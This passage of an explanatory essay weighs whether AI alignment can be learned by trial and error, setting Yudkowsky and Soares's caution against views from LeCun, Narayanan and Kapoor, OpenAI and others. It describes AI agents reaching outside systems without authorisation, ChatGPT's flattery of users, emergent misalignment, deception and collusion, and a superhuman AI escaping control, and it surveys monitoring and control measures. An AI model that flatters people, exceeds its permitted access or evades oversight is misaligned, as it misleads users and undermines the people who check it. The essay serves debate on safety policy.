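Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineering normally matures through trial and error. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes how early submarines often flooded, crashed or exploded, and how engineers learned from the wrecks. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be too dangerous for humanity to learn about superhuman AI this way, and they compare the present state of alignment to alchemy.

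Critics object to the book's evidence and its description of AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that it relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They aren't neutral, since their own critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that language models only predict text, and that programmers build the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans. If so, people can inspect and control those parts. This argument seems outdated, because companies now use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that require planning and action. Programmers still write the software around the model and can limit its access to files or the internet, but much of the model's behaviour comes from training.

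### Working devices before theory

In December 2017 the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi also compared his field to alchemy, in a talk accepting an award for an influential paper. He said alchemists had made real advances in metals, glass and medicine despite their false theories. He thought alchemy might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, but people were starting to use machine learning in health care and public debate. He wanted researchers to run simple experiments that explained why their methods worked.

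Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples included the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He added that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade, even though the networks worked well, partly because no satisfying theory explained them.

LeCun was right that the steam engine came before the theory that explained it, though nuclear reactors show that theory sometimes comes first. The steam engine also supports Rahimi's argument, because engines worked well enough to sell for decades while their boilers kept exploding. Neither man was mainly arguing about whether AI could cause a global disaster. LeCun's examples are good evidence that people can build useful AI without understanding it, but weaker evidence that they can make it safe before a very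 large failure.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more direct case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work before they benefited much from electric motors. Companies that adopt AI must also change their products, train staff and satisfy regulators, and they tend to move more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. So people are likely to see many failures before they give AI much power.

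Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the story of an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. A business would normally test a system on less important work before trusting it with something powerful, and an AI that interpreted instructions so badly would fail those tests. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

They also argue that safety doesn't have to come entirely from alignment, because a company can restrict what an AI system can reach, monitor it, and require a person to approve important actions. These measures can limit the damage from a faulty model, just as aircraft designers plan for parts to fail. Like Aaron Wildavsky, they prefer resilience to broad restrictions. They fear that if governments let only a few companies have powerful AI, everyone will depend on those companies, and fewer people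 will be able to find faults.

This argument works well for chatbots, medical software and self-driving cars, where slow adoption gives people time to learn. It works less well for the agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026, which reached outside systems without authorisation though no hospital or bank had adopted them. Slow adoption doesn't protect people from a system that causes harm during development. Better controls might have stopped the agents, so the case is stronger evidence against relying on slow adoption than against Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals.

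### Gradual deployment

AI companies have made a related argument for releasing their systems in stages. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said that gradual release would give people and governments time to adapt and let the company learn from experience. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) In a later document, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, which was one reason it initially held back GPT-2, a fairly weak model, in 2019. It now expects a series of increasingly capable systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

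Some good evidence supports this approach. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, and OpenAI restored the previous version and promised new tests. If OpenAI had kept the model private and relied on its old tests, a more capable model might later have had the same fault.

But gradual release works only if people discover harm quickly compared with how fast the systems improve. Doctors took four years to find the harm from thalidomide. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 4,000-fold ($2^{12}$) in that time. By the time people understood a harm that appeared slowly in today's models, companies might be selling very different ones.

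Each release can also increase the pressure to build the next one, since it brings in revenue and shows competitors what is possible. Gradual release may therefore provide more feedback while leaving less time to act on it.

### Slowing down and safety cases

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Slower development would give researchers time for more design loops between generations of models. If a thorough round of tests and corrections takes three months, releasing a new generation every year instead of every six months allows four rounds instead of two. The extra rounds would do little to fix faults that the tests can't detect.

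OpenAI has proposed that developers make safety cases before they continue training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. A developer would have to explain in advance why the next stage of training should be safe, instead of continuing until something goes wrong. But a safety case can leave out an important failure mode, as fault trees for nuclear reactors sometimes did.

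A safety case for AI would probably rely on several layers of protection, since no known method is fully reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether those layers would fail together. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together. Even a few shared causes of failure can remove most of the protection, as with a reactor's backup systems.

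Dung and Mai assessed whether seven conditions could make seven alignment methods fail. Three cheap methods, including RLHF, share most of their weaknesses. All but one of the methods could fail if an AI system learned to behave well in training but generalised dangerously to new situations. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act on goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than current AI for some time, so companies have little reason to switch to it.

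They also thought that two methods, debate and representation engineering, might compensate for most of each other's weaknesses. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns linked to behaviour such as dishonesty. These judgements are theoretical, and the paper isn't entirely consistent. The text describes another method, iterated amplification, as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the summary table lists it as safe from both. The paper gives good reasons to look for shared weaknesses, but it can't provide the probabilities a safety case would need.

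### The factual disagreements

A reviewer in Lawfare says Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

| Question | Answer that favours trial and error | Answer that favours caution |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly will AI improve between tests? | In fairly small steps (Christiano, OpenAI) | Perhaps in a sudden jump (Yudkowsky) |
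| Does good behaviour in tests reveal a system's aims? | Yes, if the tests are varied and careful (Harms) | Very little, because training rewards looking good (Wentworth) |
| Will methods that work on weaker AI work on stronger AI? | Often, if developers keep correcting it as it improves (Christiano) | Perhaps not once people can't check its work (Hubinger) |
| Could people recover from a serious failure? | Usually, with outside controls and slow adoption (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Not if a superhuman AI escapes control (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
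| Will companies act on warnings? | Customers and regulators will often make them (Narayanan and Kapoor) | They can make money without solving alignment (Christiano) |

Researchers can already gather evidence on the third question, and so far it is mixed. The SimHack forecasts from a small model were fairly accurate, but the behavior of GPT-4o mini gave little warning of the emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Researchers could make many more of these comparisons by publishing forecasts before each new model is trained and checking them afterwards.

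The fourth question is much harder to test, because nobody can safely let a superhuman AI escape to see whether people regain control. Experiments with weaker systems can show which controls fail, but a long run of successes wouldn't rule out failure with a stronger system.

People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. The steam engine reply puts the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10%, even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superhuman systems. Some people might consider that a good chance of success, and others an unacceptable risk. Harms and Wentworth disagree about whether success is unlikely or practically impossible, but Harms still calls the attempt reckless because he puts the chance of success at only 11%.
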